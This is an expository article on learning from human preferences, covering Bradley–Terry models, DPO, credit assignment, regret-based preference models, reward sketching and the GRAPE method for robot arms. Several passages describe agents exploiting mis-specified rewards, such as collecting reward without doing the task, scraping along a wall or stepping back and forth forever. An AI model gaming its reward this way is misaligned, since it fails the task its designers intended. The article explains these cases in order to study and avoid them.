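# Whole-trajectory and stage-by-stage preference feedback in learning from human preferences

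## Background: comparing behaviours and locating the error

Preference-based learning trains a machine to act by showing a judge pairs of its recorded behaviours and asking which one in each pair is better. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program acts in an environment by trial and error and adjusts its *policy*, the rule it uses to choose actions, to collect more reward. Usually an engineer writes the reward function by hand. This is hard to do well for a task like tidying a kitchen, and programs often find ways to collect the reward without doing the task. A judge can compare two behaviours without a handwritten reward function. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces preference-based learning to two papers from 2011 and reports that people generally find comparisons easier to give than ratings. Developers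 of large language models have since made the method a regular part of training. However, a single comparison carries little information, which matters most when a behaviour is long and only a small part of it went wrong.

### The pieces of a behaviour

A robot arm has to put a cup on a plate, which involves reaching for the cup, grasping it, carrying it across and placing it. In one attempt, the arm does the first three steps correctly but lets go too early in the last, and the cup tips over.

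The full record of that attempt, with every state the arm encountered and every action it took, is a *trajectory*. A *step* is one state together with the action taken in it, and a real arm may go through hundreds of steps in a few seconds. A *segment* is any run of consecutive steps, usually of fixed length. Its boundaries need not match those of the sub-tasks, so a segment can begin halfway through the grasp and end halfway through the carrying. A *stage* is the part of a trajectory that does one sub-task. This trajectory has four stages (reaching, grasping, carrying, placing), and only the placing failed.

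A person can evaluate any of these pieces. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) treat the size of the piece as a spectrum from a single state to an agent's general behaviour. In their household robot example, a person may tell the robot that it folded one garment well, which is feedback on a segment, or that it folded better today than last week, which is feedback on whole attempts. A *whole-trajectory comparison* is a single judgement between two complete attempts. A *stage-level comparison* is a judgement of which attempt was better at a given stage. Early experiments with neural networks used neither and showed people short clips instead.

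### From comparisons to a policy

To learn from such judgements, a program needs an assumption about how they come about. Nearly all the work in this field uses the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. Suppose every step has a reward $r(s,a)$, which depends on the state $s$ and the action $a$. Add the rewards up over the trajectory $\tau$ to get its score $R(\tau)=\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)$. The chance that the judge prefers trajectory 1 to trajectory 2 is then

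$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2)=\frac{e^{R(\tau_1)}}{e^{R(\tau_1)}+e^{R(\tau_2)}}=\sigma\big(R(\tau_1)-R(\tau_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Only the difference between the two scores matters. With equal scores the judge picks at random; a lead of 1 gives the better trajectory a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. So the model allows for mistakes, and expects most of them when the two attempts are close. (Many versions also multiply later rewards by a discount factor a little below one, which changes nothing in what follows.)

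One way to get a policy from these preferences is to train a *reward model*, a neural network that estimates the reward of each step. Training adjusts the network until its summed estimates predict the judge's choices, by minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(R(\tau^+)-R(\tau^-))$, where $\tau^+$ is the trajectory the judge preferred and $\tau^-$ is the other. Ordinary reinforcement learning then uses the network in place of the hand-written reward function. In language-model training, developers also subtract a penalty when the policy drifts from a frozen earlier copy of itself, the *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of behaviour the reward model was trained on, because the model is reliable only near that behaviour.

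The other route does without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the penalised objective just described and noticed that its best policy has an exact formula. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. Put this into the Bradley–Terry formula and $Z(x)$ cancels, because both responses answer the same prompt. What remains is a loss in which the policy itself is the only unknown:

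$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Each fraction measures how much more likely a response has become since training began. A response that was already common under the reference policy therefore gets no credit for that. With a small $\beta$, the policy has to move further from the reference to represent the same strength of preference.

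Direct preference optimization (DPO) compares whole responses, but a language model writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the logarithm of a response's probability is a sum over tokens. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) used this to rewrite the loss for trajectories, replacing each whole-response term with $\beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$. They proved that the loss can represent any token-by-token reward, provided that the two trajectories start in the same state and run to the end. Two answers to one prompt meet that condition, but a robot's attempts at placing a cup often start in different states, since the cup may hang at a different angle in each grip. A term for the value of the starting state then stays in the formula. The interpretation also does not hold in general for continuous spaces, such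 as the movements of a robot arm.

### One label, several explanations

*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which actions in a trajectory caused its result. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) traces the idea to Richard Sutton's 1984 work and illustrates it with chess, where the player is rewarded only at the end of the game, even though the last move alone did not win it. A whole-trajectory comparison gives the learner even less information, because it shows only which attempt was better and doesn't provide a score.

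A five-step version of the cup task, with two steps for carrying, shows the difficulty. Attempt A succeeds, attempt B tips the cup at the end, and the judge prefers A. Here are three ways a reward model might fit that preference.

| Explanation | Attempt | Reach | Grasp | Carry | Carry | Place | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The placing was bad | A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| | B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
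| Everything was a little worse | A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| | B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 |
| The grasp was bad | A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| | B | 1 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

All three explanations give A a lead of 3, so they predict the judge's choice with the same probability, 95%, and have the same training loss, about 0.049. The label therefore gives no reason to choose among them, yet they would train very different arms. An arm that learns from the last explanation will avoid a good grasp and keep tipping cups, since it earns full reward for doing so. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for five-step segments and attributes it to a mismatch between training, which constrains only the sum of the rewards, and the reinforcement learning that follows, which uses the model's rewards for single steps. Its remedy is to update the policy on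 whole segments as well.

The table assumes that the two attempts differ a little at every step, as two movements of a real arm do. If the first four steps had been identical, the model would have had to give them identical rewards, and the whole difference would have come from the placing. Further comparisons can therefore isolate the placing. Suppose attempt C repeats B's first four steps exactly and then places the cup as A did. C should beat B with a probability of 95% if the placing was bad, 65% if everything was a little worse, and 50% if the grasp was bad. A few such pairs would show which explanation is right, but a pair that differs only in the placing is, in effect, a stage-level comparison of the placing.

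Given unlimited data, whole-trajectory comparisons can serve the same purpose without such careful matching. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what a learner could recover from unlimited comparisons by a judge who errs exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Comparisons of fragments of every length, down to single steps, fix the reward of every possible step. Comparisons of complete trajectories leave some freedom, chiefly *potential shaping*, which moves reward from one step to another so that the changes cancel over the trajectory. For example, the step that picks the cup up could gain 2 and the step that lets it go could lose 2. This freedom is harmless to an agent that stays in the same environment, because potential shaping never changes which policy is best. So the ambiguity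 in the table is mainly a problem of limited data. Skalse and colleagues leave open how much a learner can recover from a data set of a given size, which matters in practice because comparisons cost money.

DPO has no reward table, but the same problem appears in its updates. The gradient of its loss raises the log-probability of the preferred trajectory and lowers that of the other, with a single weight for the pair. This weight is $\beta/2$ at the start of training, when the policy still equals the reference, and it applies to all five of B's actions, including the four sound ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language-model agents, warns against the tempting shortcut of pairing whole runs, because a failed run is usually mostly correct. It reports that the shortcut lowers the success rate by about 6.5%, a second-hand figure from measurements of a trajectory-level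 method named TGPO.

Some of this misplaced blame should cancel out over many pairs, since a good grasp also turns up in successful attempts, where the update pushes it back up. There is a hint of this in an experiment by Rafailov and colleagues, who trained a model with DPO on comparisons of whole summaries. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and planted two errors in it, changing a salary of 38,000 to 250,000 and an entry-level job to a management one. The trained model's token-by-token rewards singled out the planted errors and changed little for the other words. But the errors were glaring, and Rafailov and colleagues stress that the observation is qualitative and covers only a few examples. Other results are less encouraging. In *Se-DPO* (2026), which adds a learned weight for each token, the top fifth of tokens by credit early in training overlapped by only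 33.6% with the top fifth at the end. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a standard reward model gave almost the same reward to every step of a segment, much like the middle explanation in the table.

### Three questions that are often run together

Discussions of "fine-grained feedback" tend to mix up how large a piece the judge looks at, how large a piece the learning rule updates, and who or what the judge is.

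The piece of behaviour that is judged can be larger or smaller than the piece that is updated. It is larger when a reward model is trained on judgements of whole trajectories and then queried at every step. It is also larger in iStar, a method for language-model agents, which *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) describes as learning rewards for single steps from comparisons of trajectories. This is not step-level feedback, because nobody has judged a step. Conversely, one can collect a verdict on every stage and add them up into a single label for the trajectory, but the learning rule then cannot use the stage-level detail.

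The surveys do not always distinguish the granularity of the preference labels from the granularity of credit assignment. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) defines granularity as a property of the labels, but its token-level group includes a method that turns comparisons of whole sentences into token rewards. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) uses "granularity" for the level at which an algorithm assigns credit, regardless of how detailed the labels are.

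Many experiments use no human judge, although the word "preference" suggests one. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that much of the research tests new methods on simulated feedback, perhaps because human feedback is slow to collect and varies in quality. A *computed label* comes from a formula, a simulator or another model. For example, the step-by-step pairs that *What Broke & Why* recommends come from an automatic guardrail that passes or fails each action.

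### Two opposed expectations

The case for smaller pieces follows from the table, because a judge who compares only the two placings can with one label rule out the grasp as the explanation. Kaufmann and colleagues agree that fine-grained feedback is much easier to learn from, but they add that people often find it tedious or impractical to give, and that a longer stretch of behaviour supplies context. Context matters because a stage can look good by itself and still spoil the next one. For example, an arm that grasps the cup by the rim may win on grasping and then be unable to set it down. Liu and colleagues list this danger, that improving single steps can harm the whole, among the drawbacks of step-level training, along with the need to decide where one step ends and the next begins.

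Knox and colleagues found in 2022 that when people choose between short segments, their choices depend less on the reward collected in each than on how far each falls short of the best possible behaviour. For this reason, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which computes its labels from summed reward, compares full trajectories, even though this makes credit assignment harder.

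The evidence on whether people make more mistakes when judging smaller pieces is mixed, and most of it comes from neighbouring fields. *Filling the Blanks* (2023), which studied recordings of daily activities, observed more inconsistent and even wrong labels as the pieces got smaller. *Learning to Verify Summary Facts with Fine-Grained LLM Feedback* (2024) reports that existing human labels of detailed errors in summaries have a kappa below 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But *LongEval* (2023) found that when annotators scored long summaries for faithfulness to the source, scores varied less between those who judged small units (a standard deviation of 7.8 points out of 100) than between those who judged the whole summary (14.0). *CQA-Eval* (2025), which covered doctors' and models' answers to clinical questions, measured agreement on correctness at 0.88 to 0.90 for fine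 labels and 0.74 for coarse ones, but its results were inconclusive for whether an answer communicated the risks.

The studies may conflict partly because they measured different things. An average of many small judgements can be stable even when each one is unreliable, but that average does little to help a learner identify which step failed. Effort also matters. Annotators in *CQA-Eval* rated the fine-grained task as more work (4.83 against 4.00), though labelling only part of each answer gave comparable results at half the cost. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (2024), which studied image generation, found at least one setting in which detailed feedback brought no immediate gain, and advises care when the annotation budget is fixed.

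Computed labels avoid these difficulties because a simulator can score a single stage as easily as a whole trajectory and does not get tired. Experiments with computed labels can test whether finer labels help a learner locate the error, but not whether people would give such labels reliably or how much effort this would take.

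## Human judgements of short clips and marked errors

Researchers first turned to short clips to save human time. In earlier experiments by Riad Akrour and colleagues, people compared whole trajectories on fairly simple tasks. Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train deep neural networks on video games and simulated robots, which takes far more labels, so in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) they showed people clips of one to two seconds. They gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group in less than ten times the human time. Each comparison thus took less than a tenth as long, although the tasks were different.

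### Why a second or two

Most of the labels came from contractors who had read one or two sentences about the task. For each pair of clips, they could pick the better one, call the two equal, or say they could not compare them, in which case the program discarded the pair. An answer took three to five seconds on average, and an experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Christiano and colleagues priced 5,000 labels at about $36, at the US minimum wage, and the computing at about $25.

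Their reward model used the Bradley–Terry formula with rewards summed over the clip, plus an assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time. On most of the simulated robot tasks, human labels were between half as effective and just as effective as computed labels.

Christiano and colleagues tried to use the shortest clips for which judging time was already growing with length. Very short clips saved little time, because people needed a while just to work out what they were looking at. For longer clips, judging time grew roughly in line with length. Longer clips also gave the reward model more information per clip, but less per frame. Lengthening a very short clip therefore adds information for little extra judging time, but once judging time grows with length, doubling the length roughly doubles the time and less than doubles the information.

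Christiano and colleagues also tested comparisons of two single frames, the extreme case. The agents did much worse, and the researchers concluded that the agents would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. This test covered only the robot tasks and used 700 computed labels, which always favoured the frame with the higher true reward. So comparing single frames gives less information than comparing clips, even when the judge makes no mistakes. The only information on how well people judge frames comes from remarks about the Atari games, where longer clips were often easier to compare because they gave more context. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because the short clips were confusing.

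Clips have stayed about this long. In *CLARIFY* (2025), the experimenters themselves labelled 1.5-second clips. In *STAIR* (2025), which examined whether people favour clips from later stages of a task, the experimenters labelled one-second clips. Experimenters know the task well, so they probably need less context than a contractor would.

### Judging a clip by where it leads

Summing the reward in a clip makes sense if people judge only what happens in it. But a clip often ends before the consequences of the actions in it appear, and people can anticipate them. In the driving game Enduro, Christiano and colleagues found that people tended to reward any progress towards passing another car. An agent trained on those labels did better than one trained with the same kind of algorithm on the game's real score, which random exploration could rarely earn.

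In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) illustrate the problem with two clips of a speeding car. One ends just before the car crashes into a brick wall. In the other, the car is already close to the wall and avoids a crash but gets scraped. Most people would probably prefer the second clip, even though it is the only one that shows any damage.

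Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its *regret*, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. (The regret in theorems about learning speed is a different quantity, the reward an agent loses while it learns.) Let $V^*(s)$ be the most reward that an agent could still collect from state $s$. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip $\sigma$ that begins in state $b$ and ends in state $e$ is

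$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(b)-\big(R(\sigma)+V^*(e)\big),$$

where $R(\sigma)$ is the reward inside the clip. This is what the agent could have had at the start, minus what it collected and what it can still get. Suppose that a scrape costs 1 and a crash costs 10.

| Clip | Reward inside | Best possible from the start | Best possible from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading for the wall | 0 | 0 | −10 | 10 |
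| Escaping with a scrape | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The regret-based preference model puts these numbers into the same sigmoid as before, but gives the clip with lower regret the higher probability of being preferred. It predicts a preference for the second clip with near certainty, whereas the summed-reward model gives the first clip a 73% chance of being preferred.

Suppose one clip shows a car driving at a wall and ends a second before the crash, while a second clip shows the car scraping along the wall. If a person prefers the second clip, a learner that assumes people compare summed reward will misread the label and infer that the second clip contained more reward. It could fit the label by lowering the reward for driving at the wall, which would be harmless, or by raising the reward for scraping along it, which would teach the car to scrape. If the first clip had run for another second, it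 would have included the crash, and summed reward would have given the right answer.

When an action can have several results, Knox and colleagues measure it by its average result rather than its result in the clip. Buying a lottery ticket that loses money on average is therefore a mistake even in a clip where the ticket wins. The regret of a clip is the sum of $V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ over its steps, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and behaves as well as possible afterwards. Each term is the negative of the action's *advantage* under the best policy.

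A learner can also misread preferences between short clips if it assumes that people compare summed rewards. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, and one clip shows two steps towards the goal while another shows two steps away. The summed reward is −2 in both, but the regret is 0 in the first clip and 4 in the second, so people should clearly prefer the first. A summed-reward learner can fit this preference only by giving each step towards the goal a reward 2 higher than each step away. Rewards of −1 and −3 would fit, as would 1.5 and −0.5. With the first set, the agent walks to the goal. With the second, it gains a total of 1 each time it steps forward and back, so it keeps doing that and never reaches the goal.

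Adding the same constant to every step's reward does not change a comparison of two equally long clips, so these comparisons cannot determine it. A pair in which one clip reaches the goal early and stops can determine the constant, as long as the learner knows that no reward follows. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited labels based on regret always identify the best policies, but that labels based on summed reward may not when attempts can differ in length.

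### A delivery van and 50 people

Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small paid jobs, to find out which model describes people better. Each learned to steer a delivery van around a grid of 100 squares, with the rewards expressed in dollars. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface. Coins and roadblocks each changed the total by $1. The subjects then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, each three moves long.

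The researchers dropped 58 people who did badly on a comprehension test and another 35 who had at some point preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. That left 50 people and 1,812 labels. They measured each model by its average loss, $-\log$ of the probability it gave to the person's answer. Regret predicted the answers better than summed reward, but neither did very well. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69, while summed reward had a loss of 0.62 and regret 0.57. Those last two losses correspond to giving the person's answer a typical probability of 54% and 56%.

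More interesting is what people paid attention to. The regret model compares two clips by the quantity

$$\underbrace{R(\sigma_1)-R(\sigma_2)}_{\text{reward inside}}+\underbrace{V^*(e_1)-V^*(e_2)}_{\text{where they end}}-\underbrace{\big(V^*(b_1)-V^*(b_2)\big)}_{\text{where they begin}}.$$

Knox and colleagues also fitted a model in which these three parts could have different weights, which lowered the loss to 0.55. With the weight on the reward inside the clip set to 1, the weight on the end of the clip was 0.94 and the weight on the beginning was −0.53. In the same order, the weights would be 1, 1 and −1 for pure regret and 1, 0 and 0 for summed reward. People cared almost as much about where the van ended up as about the reward it collected on the way, and they allowed for a bad starting position only about half as much as regret requires. The same may well apply to stages, so someone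 comparing two grasps would probably mark down the grasp by the rim even if it scored no lower for grasping alone.

With all the labels, both models led to nearly optimal driving, but with random subsets of about 90 labels or fewer, the regret model did so more often. The summed-reward model also depended heavily on pairs in which a clip ended early, which the researchers had added partway through to help it. Without those pairs, its policy scored −12.7 and the regret model's scored 0.999, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and perfect driving scores 1.

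The experiment favours regret in some respects. Knox and colleagues deliberately chose many pairs on which the two models disagree, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pairs. They kept only about a third of their subjects, all of whom knew the exact rewards. The regret model also needs $V^*$, which depends on the reward function the learner is trying to find. On a small grid, they could approximate $V^*$ from policies prepared in advance, but this is much harder for a robot arm with cameras.

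Other evidence also suggests that people do not simply add up rewards. For *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared robot clips, with each clip's summed reward printed above it as a tiebreaker. In one kind of pair, most chose the clip with the lower number because the higher-scoring movement looked clumsy or indirect. Knox and colleagues suspect that training or interface design could influence whether people judge by summed reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) followed this up with experiments that tried to bring people's judgements closer to a chosen preference model.

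### Longer clips and whole trajectories

Knox and colleagues tested how clip length affects learning, using computed labels on 30 random versions of the delivery task. The clips had between 1 and 20 moves, and the summed-reward and regret models each learned from labels generated by their own formulas. For summed reward, longer clips led to better policies. The average rank correlation between length and success was 0.80 with error-free labels and 0.51 with noisy ones. For regret, length made little difference. At 20 moves with error-free labels, the two models did about equally well.

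One reason may be that a longer clip includes more of the consequences of its own moves, so summed reward leaves out less. But the test counted a label on 20 moves the same as a label on one, although a person would need longer to give it. Knox and colleagues expect a trade-off, since a longer clip covers more moves but makes it harder to work out which of them mattered.

The regret model explains why *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* compares full trajectories. If people judge by regret, computed labels should also be based on regret, but calculating $V^*$ takes far too much computation for the paper's tasks, which include setting pandemic restrictions and dosing insulin. Summed reward is easy to calculate, but on short clips it would produce labels that people would not give. Full trajectories avoid this problem because, if both attempts begin in the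 same state and end in the same state, the last two parts of the formula above cancel, and summed reward and regret give the same label (again assuming that actions have predictable results). Full trajectories also make credit assignment harder, which the paper suggests may have caused some of the noise in its results.

This is a good argument about how to imitate a human judge, but it doesn't show that people are good at judging full trajectories. One attempt at the insulin task lasts 5,760 steps, and the paper says it is unclear whether people would judge whole attempts by regret. Another option with a human judge is to keep the short clip and change the learning rule, provided the learner can estimate $V^*$ well enough.

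### Marking the good and bad parts

A judge can also mark where a trajectory goes wrong. Cui and Niekum observed in *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (2018) that two whole trajectories are hard to compare when each goes wrong in a different place. Asking for the best action in a single state is also awkward, because people are not used to judging states out of context. Their program instead shows a person one complete trajectory, which the person cuts into sections and labels good or bad. For the cup that tipped over, the person can label all five steps with one cut before the placing, marking everything before it as good and everything after it as bad.

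The learning rule treats "good" as a claim that the action was the best one available in that state. For a candidate reward function $R$, the probability that action $a$ deserves this label is

$$p_R(s,a)=\frac{e^{\alpha Q(s,a,R)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\alpha Q(s,a',R)}},$$

where $Q$ is the total future reward if the agent takes the action and then behaves as well as possible, and $\alpha$ expresses how far to trust the labels. A "bad" label has probability $1-p_R(s,a)$. Multiplying these probabilities over all the labelled steps gives a score for $R$, and the program uses the scores to draw a sample of plausible reward functions.

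A single cut and two labels nearly settle which of the three explanations of the tipped cup is right, although all three predicted the whole-trajectory comparison equally well. Suppose that the only alternative at each step was what the successful attempt did, that a choice at one step doesn't affect the later ones, and that $\alpha$ is 1. The marks "good, good, good, good, bad" then have a probability of about 78% if the placing was bad, about 1% if everything was a little worse, and about 0.2% if the grasp was bad.

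The rule also avoids the mistake with the speeding car. Because $Q$ includes future reward, driving at the wall counts as a bad action even if the crash comes after the recording ends. However, the rule assumes that people judge each action given the state the robot is already in. After a poor grasp, carrying the cup carefully may be the best action left, so it should be marked good. Someone who marks everything after the first mistake as bad would teach the robot that careful carrying is wrong.

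The program also chooses which trajectory to show. It finds the best behaviour for each reward function in its sample, then picks the trajectory whose labels should provide the most information about the reward. Choosing the most informative action at every step instead can make the robot move back and forth for no visible reason, which is hard for a person to judge.

Cui and Niekum tested the method in simulation, on grid worlds and an object-placement task. They report that it compared favourably with an earlier method and with randomly chosen questions, in both policy quality and labelling effort. In a later test on 8×8 grids, *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that their method learned more from each trajectory than a newer one did but took much longer to run, which matters if someone is waiting for the next question.

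Marking a recording also requires software that lets people replay it and place the cuts. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021) points out that a person who gives feedback while the robot is moving needs only a button. But live feedback can be erratic. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) collected real-time ratings from 50 evaluators, and in its examples from three games, nearly identical stretches of behaviour received very different ratings at different moments. Some of this variation could come from people changing their scale as they go. A method that used only the order of the ratings would be less sensitive to such changes.

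### Drawing a curve of progress

*Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019) uses *reward sketching*, in which people draw a curve under a video of a robot to show how close the robot is to finishing the task at each moment. The curve runs from 0 to 1, and a green band at the top marks success. People draw while scrubbing through the video, so one person can label hundreds of frames a minute. In the cup example, the curve would climb during the reach, the grasp and the carrying, then drop at the point of the mistake, when the cup tips over.

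Cabi and colleagues found that people largely agreed about which moments in a recording were better than others, but often disagreed about the overall scale. They therefore trained the reward model on the order of the frames and not on the height of the curve. Take two frames $x$ and $y$ from the same recording. If the person drew $y$ more than 0.2 above $x$, the loss is

$$\max\{0,\;r(x)-r(y)+0.1\},$$

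which reaches zero only when the model's reward for $y$ is at least 0.1 higher than its reward for $x$. A second term, with ten times the weight, deals with success. Frames drawn above 0.85 should get a reward of at least 0.9, and frames drawn below that level should get no more than 0.7.

A recording of 200 frames contains 19,900 pairs of frames, so one curve yields many comparisons, though they are far from independent. The ranking term compares two moments in one attempt, never two attempts at the same stage, so these are not stage-level comparisons. They can train the model to rate holding the cup above having dropped it, but they don't provide direct information about which of two grasps was better.

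Cabi and colleagues collected between 585 and 1,201 sketches for each of their three main tasks. The reward model then scored a much larger store of old recordings, and the robot learned from those without further practice. Early versions of the model sometimes gave high rewards to undesired behaviour. When this happened, someone sketched a few of those recordings and the researchers trained the model again, usually two or three times in all.

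The final robot lifted a block in 80% of attempts and stacked one block on another in 60%. With objects it had never seen, the figures were 50% and 40%. Each of these figures comes from only ten starting positions. The robot also lifted a cloth in 74% of 50 attempts. In a separate experiment, a robot learned within eight hours to plug in a USB stick more than 80% of the time, using 100 sketched demonstrations and about 65 further sketches.

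These results show that people can supply frame-by-frame judgements quickly enough to train a real robot. The additional tests varied the robot data and the learning algorithm but not the kind of feedback, so they don't show that sketches work better than whole-trajectory comparisons. Sketching needs a task with a clear direction of progress. Cabi and colleagues say it would be hard to use where speed matters or where the movement repeats, as in walking. Comparisons of short clips can handle repeated movements. Christiano and colleagues used 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do one backflip after another.

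## GRAPE: stage costs combined into one verdict per trajectory

Clips, marks and sketches all need a person to watch the robot. *GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2024) uses programs to compare attempts instead. It measures how well each stage of an attempt went, combines the measurements into one score, and trains the robot only on which of two attempts scored higher. It was an early use of preference training for *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that take a camera image and an instruction, such as "put the carrot on the plate", and output the next movement of a robot arm.

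GRAPE builds on OpenVLA, a model of this kind with seven billion parameters. OpenVLA expresses each movement in a small set of action tokens, so computing the probability of a movement is as easy as computing the probability of a sentence. A DPO-style loss needs this probability. Developers usually train such models to imitate recorded demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues object that these recordings contain only successes, and that the people who made them had different priorities, such as speed or safety, that are not explicit in the data.

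### From five attempts to one pair

GRAPE starts with a model trained by imitation and has it attempt each task five times. On the real robot, a vision-language model named Hamster uses an image of the starting scene to divide the task into stages. For putting a grape on a plate, the stages are grasping the grape, moving it to the plate and placing it. Image-recognition models then locate the points that matter, such as the centre of the grape.

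GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, writes a short Python function for each stage that computes the stage cost from the positions of the gripper and the other points. Zhang and colleagues print the functions for putting a grape in a black bowl. When the aim is only to finish the task, the cost of the first stage is the distance from the gripper to the grape, and the cost of the other two is the distance from the gripper to the bowl. When the aim is safety, the first function assigns a cost of 1 unless the gripper is above the grape, and the second adds a cost for every obstacle closer than 0.1. The method can also ignore costs below a chosen threshold.

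These are rough measures. According to its comment, the last function ensures that the grape rests in the bowl, but it only checks the gripper's position, so an arm that dropped the grape on the way would receive no extra penalty.

The program now combines the stage costs $C_1,\dots,C_S$ of a trajectory $\tau$ into an external score, and adds two more terms:

$$R_{\text{ext}}(\tau)=\prod_{i=1}^{S}e^{-C_i},\qquad \text{score}(\tau)=0.01\,\log\pi(\tau)+0.01\,R_{\text{ext}}(\tau)+2\,I_{\text{success}}(\tau).$$

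The first term is the log-probability that the policy gives to the trajectory. Zhang and colleagues include it because they think a good trajectory should score well under both an outside judge and the model. The last term is 1 if the trajectory succeeded and 0 if it failed.

Finally, the program ranks the attempts at each task and pairs each of the top $m$ with each of the bottom $m$, giving $m^2$ pairs. In the experiments, it paired only the best of the five attempts with the worst. For the real-robot data, Zhang and colleagues kept 30 of 75 attempts at 15 tasks, enough for one pair per task. The policy trained on these pairs can then make new attempts, and the process can repeat. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) borrows this scheme, but scores several outputs for the same image and instruction and pairs the highest-scoring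 with the lowest-scoring.

All these preferences are computed labels. Someone may have had to record whether the real arm succeeded, but nobody compared two attempts.

### The product is a sum in disguise

Zhang and colleagues multiply exponentials instead of adding up the costs because they want to reflect how stages depend on each other, since an attempt that starts badly will probably continue badly. But multiplying exponentials adds their exponents:

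$$\prod_{i=1}^{S}e^{-C_i}=e^{-(C_1+C_2+\dots+C_S)}.$$

The external score always falls as the sum of the stage costs rises, so by itself it ranks trajectories exactly as the plain sum would. It also ignores the order of the stages, so costs of 0.6 for the grasp and 0.1 for the placing give the same score as 0.1 for the grasp and 0.6 for the placing. If a poor grasp makes the placing worse, the placing cost rises, but that would raise a plain sum too.

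The exponential matters only when the program adds the other two terms, because it maps every total cost into the range from 0 to 1. It also means that differences in stage cost have little effect among bad attempts. Raising the total cost from 0.1 to 0.6 lowers the external score by 0.36, but raising it from 2.1 to 2.6 lowers the score by only 0.05.

With the published weights, the stage costs hardly count among good attempts either. They can change the final score by at most 0.01, while success changes it by 2. The policy's own probability also outweighs them, since an attempt with 70 actions, each with a probability of 0.5, has a log-probability of about −49 and so loses 0.49 points. Under the formula as written, stage costs can settle only near-ties between attempts that both succeeded or both failed. Zhang and colleagues say they chose the weights so that the three terms would contribute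 comparably, and in the instructions published with their code, they advise users to adjust the cost weights and thresholds until the terms do. But no such adjustment can raise $e^{-C}$ above 1 if costs are never negative, so the code may scale the terms differently from the paper.

### One weight for every action

Zhang and colleagues call their training rule *trajectory-wise preference optimization* (TPO). It is the trajectory form of the DPO loss, with a sum over the robot's actions in place of the sum over tokens. For a preferred trajectory $\tau^+$ and a rejected one $\tau^-$ that begin in the same state, let

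$$h=\beta\left(\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^+\mid s_t^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^+\mid s_t^+)}-\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^-\mid s_t^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^-\mid s_t^-)}\right),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{TPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(h)\big].$$

The derivative of $-\log\sigma(h)$ with respect to $h$ is $-\sigma(-h)$, and the reference policy is frozen, so the gradient for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-h)\left(\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t^+\mid s_t^+)-\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t^-\mid s_t^-)\right).$$

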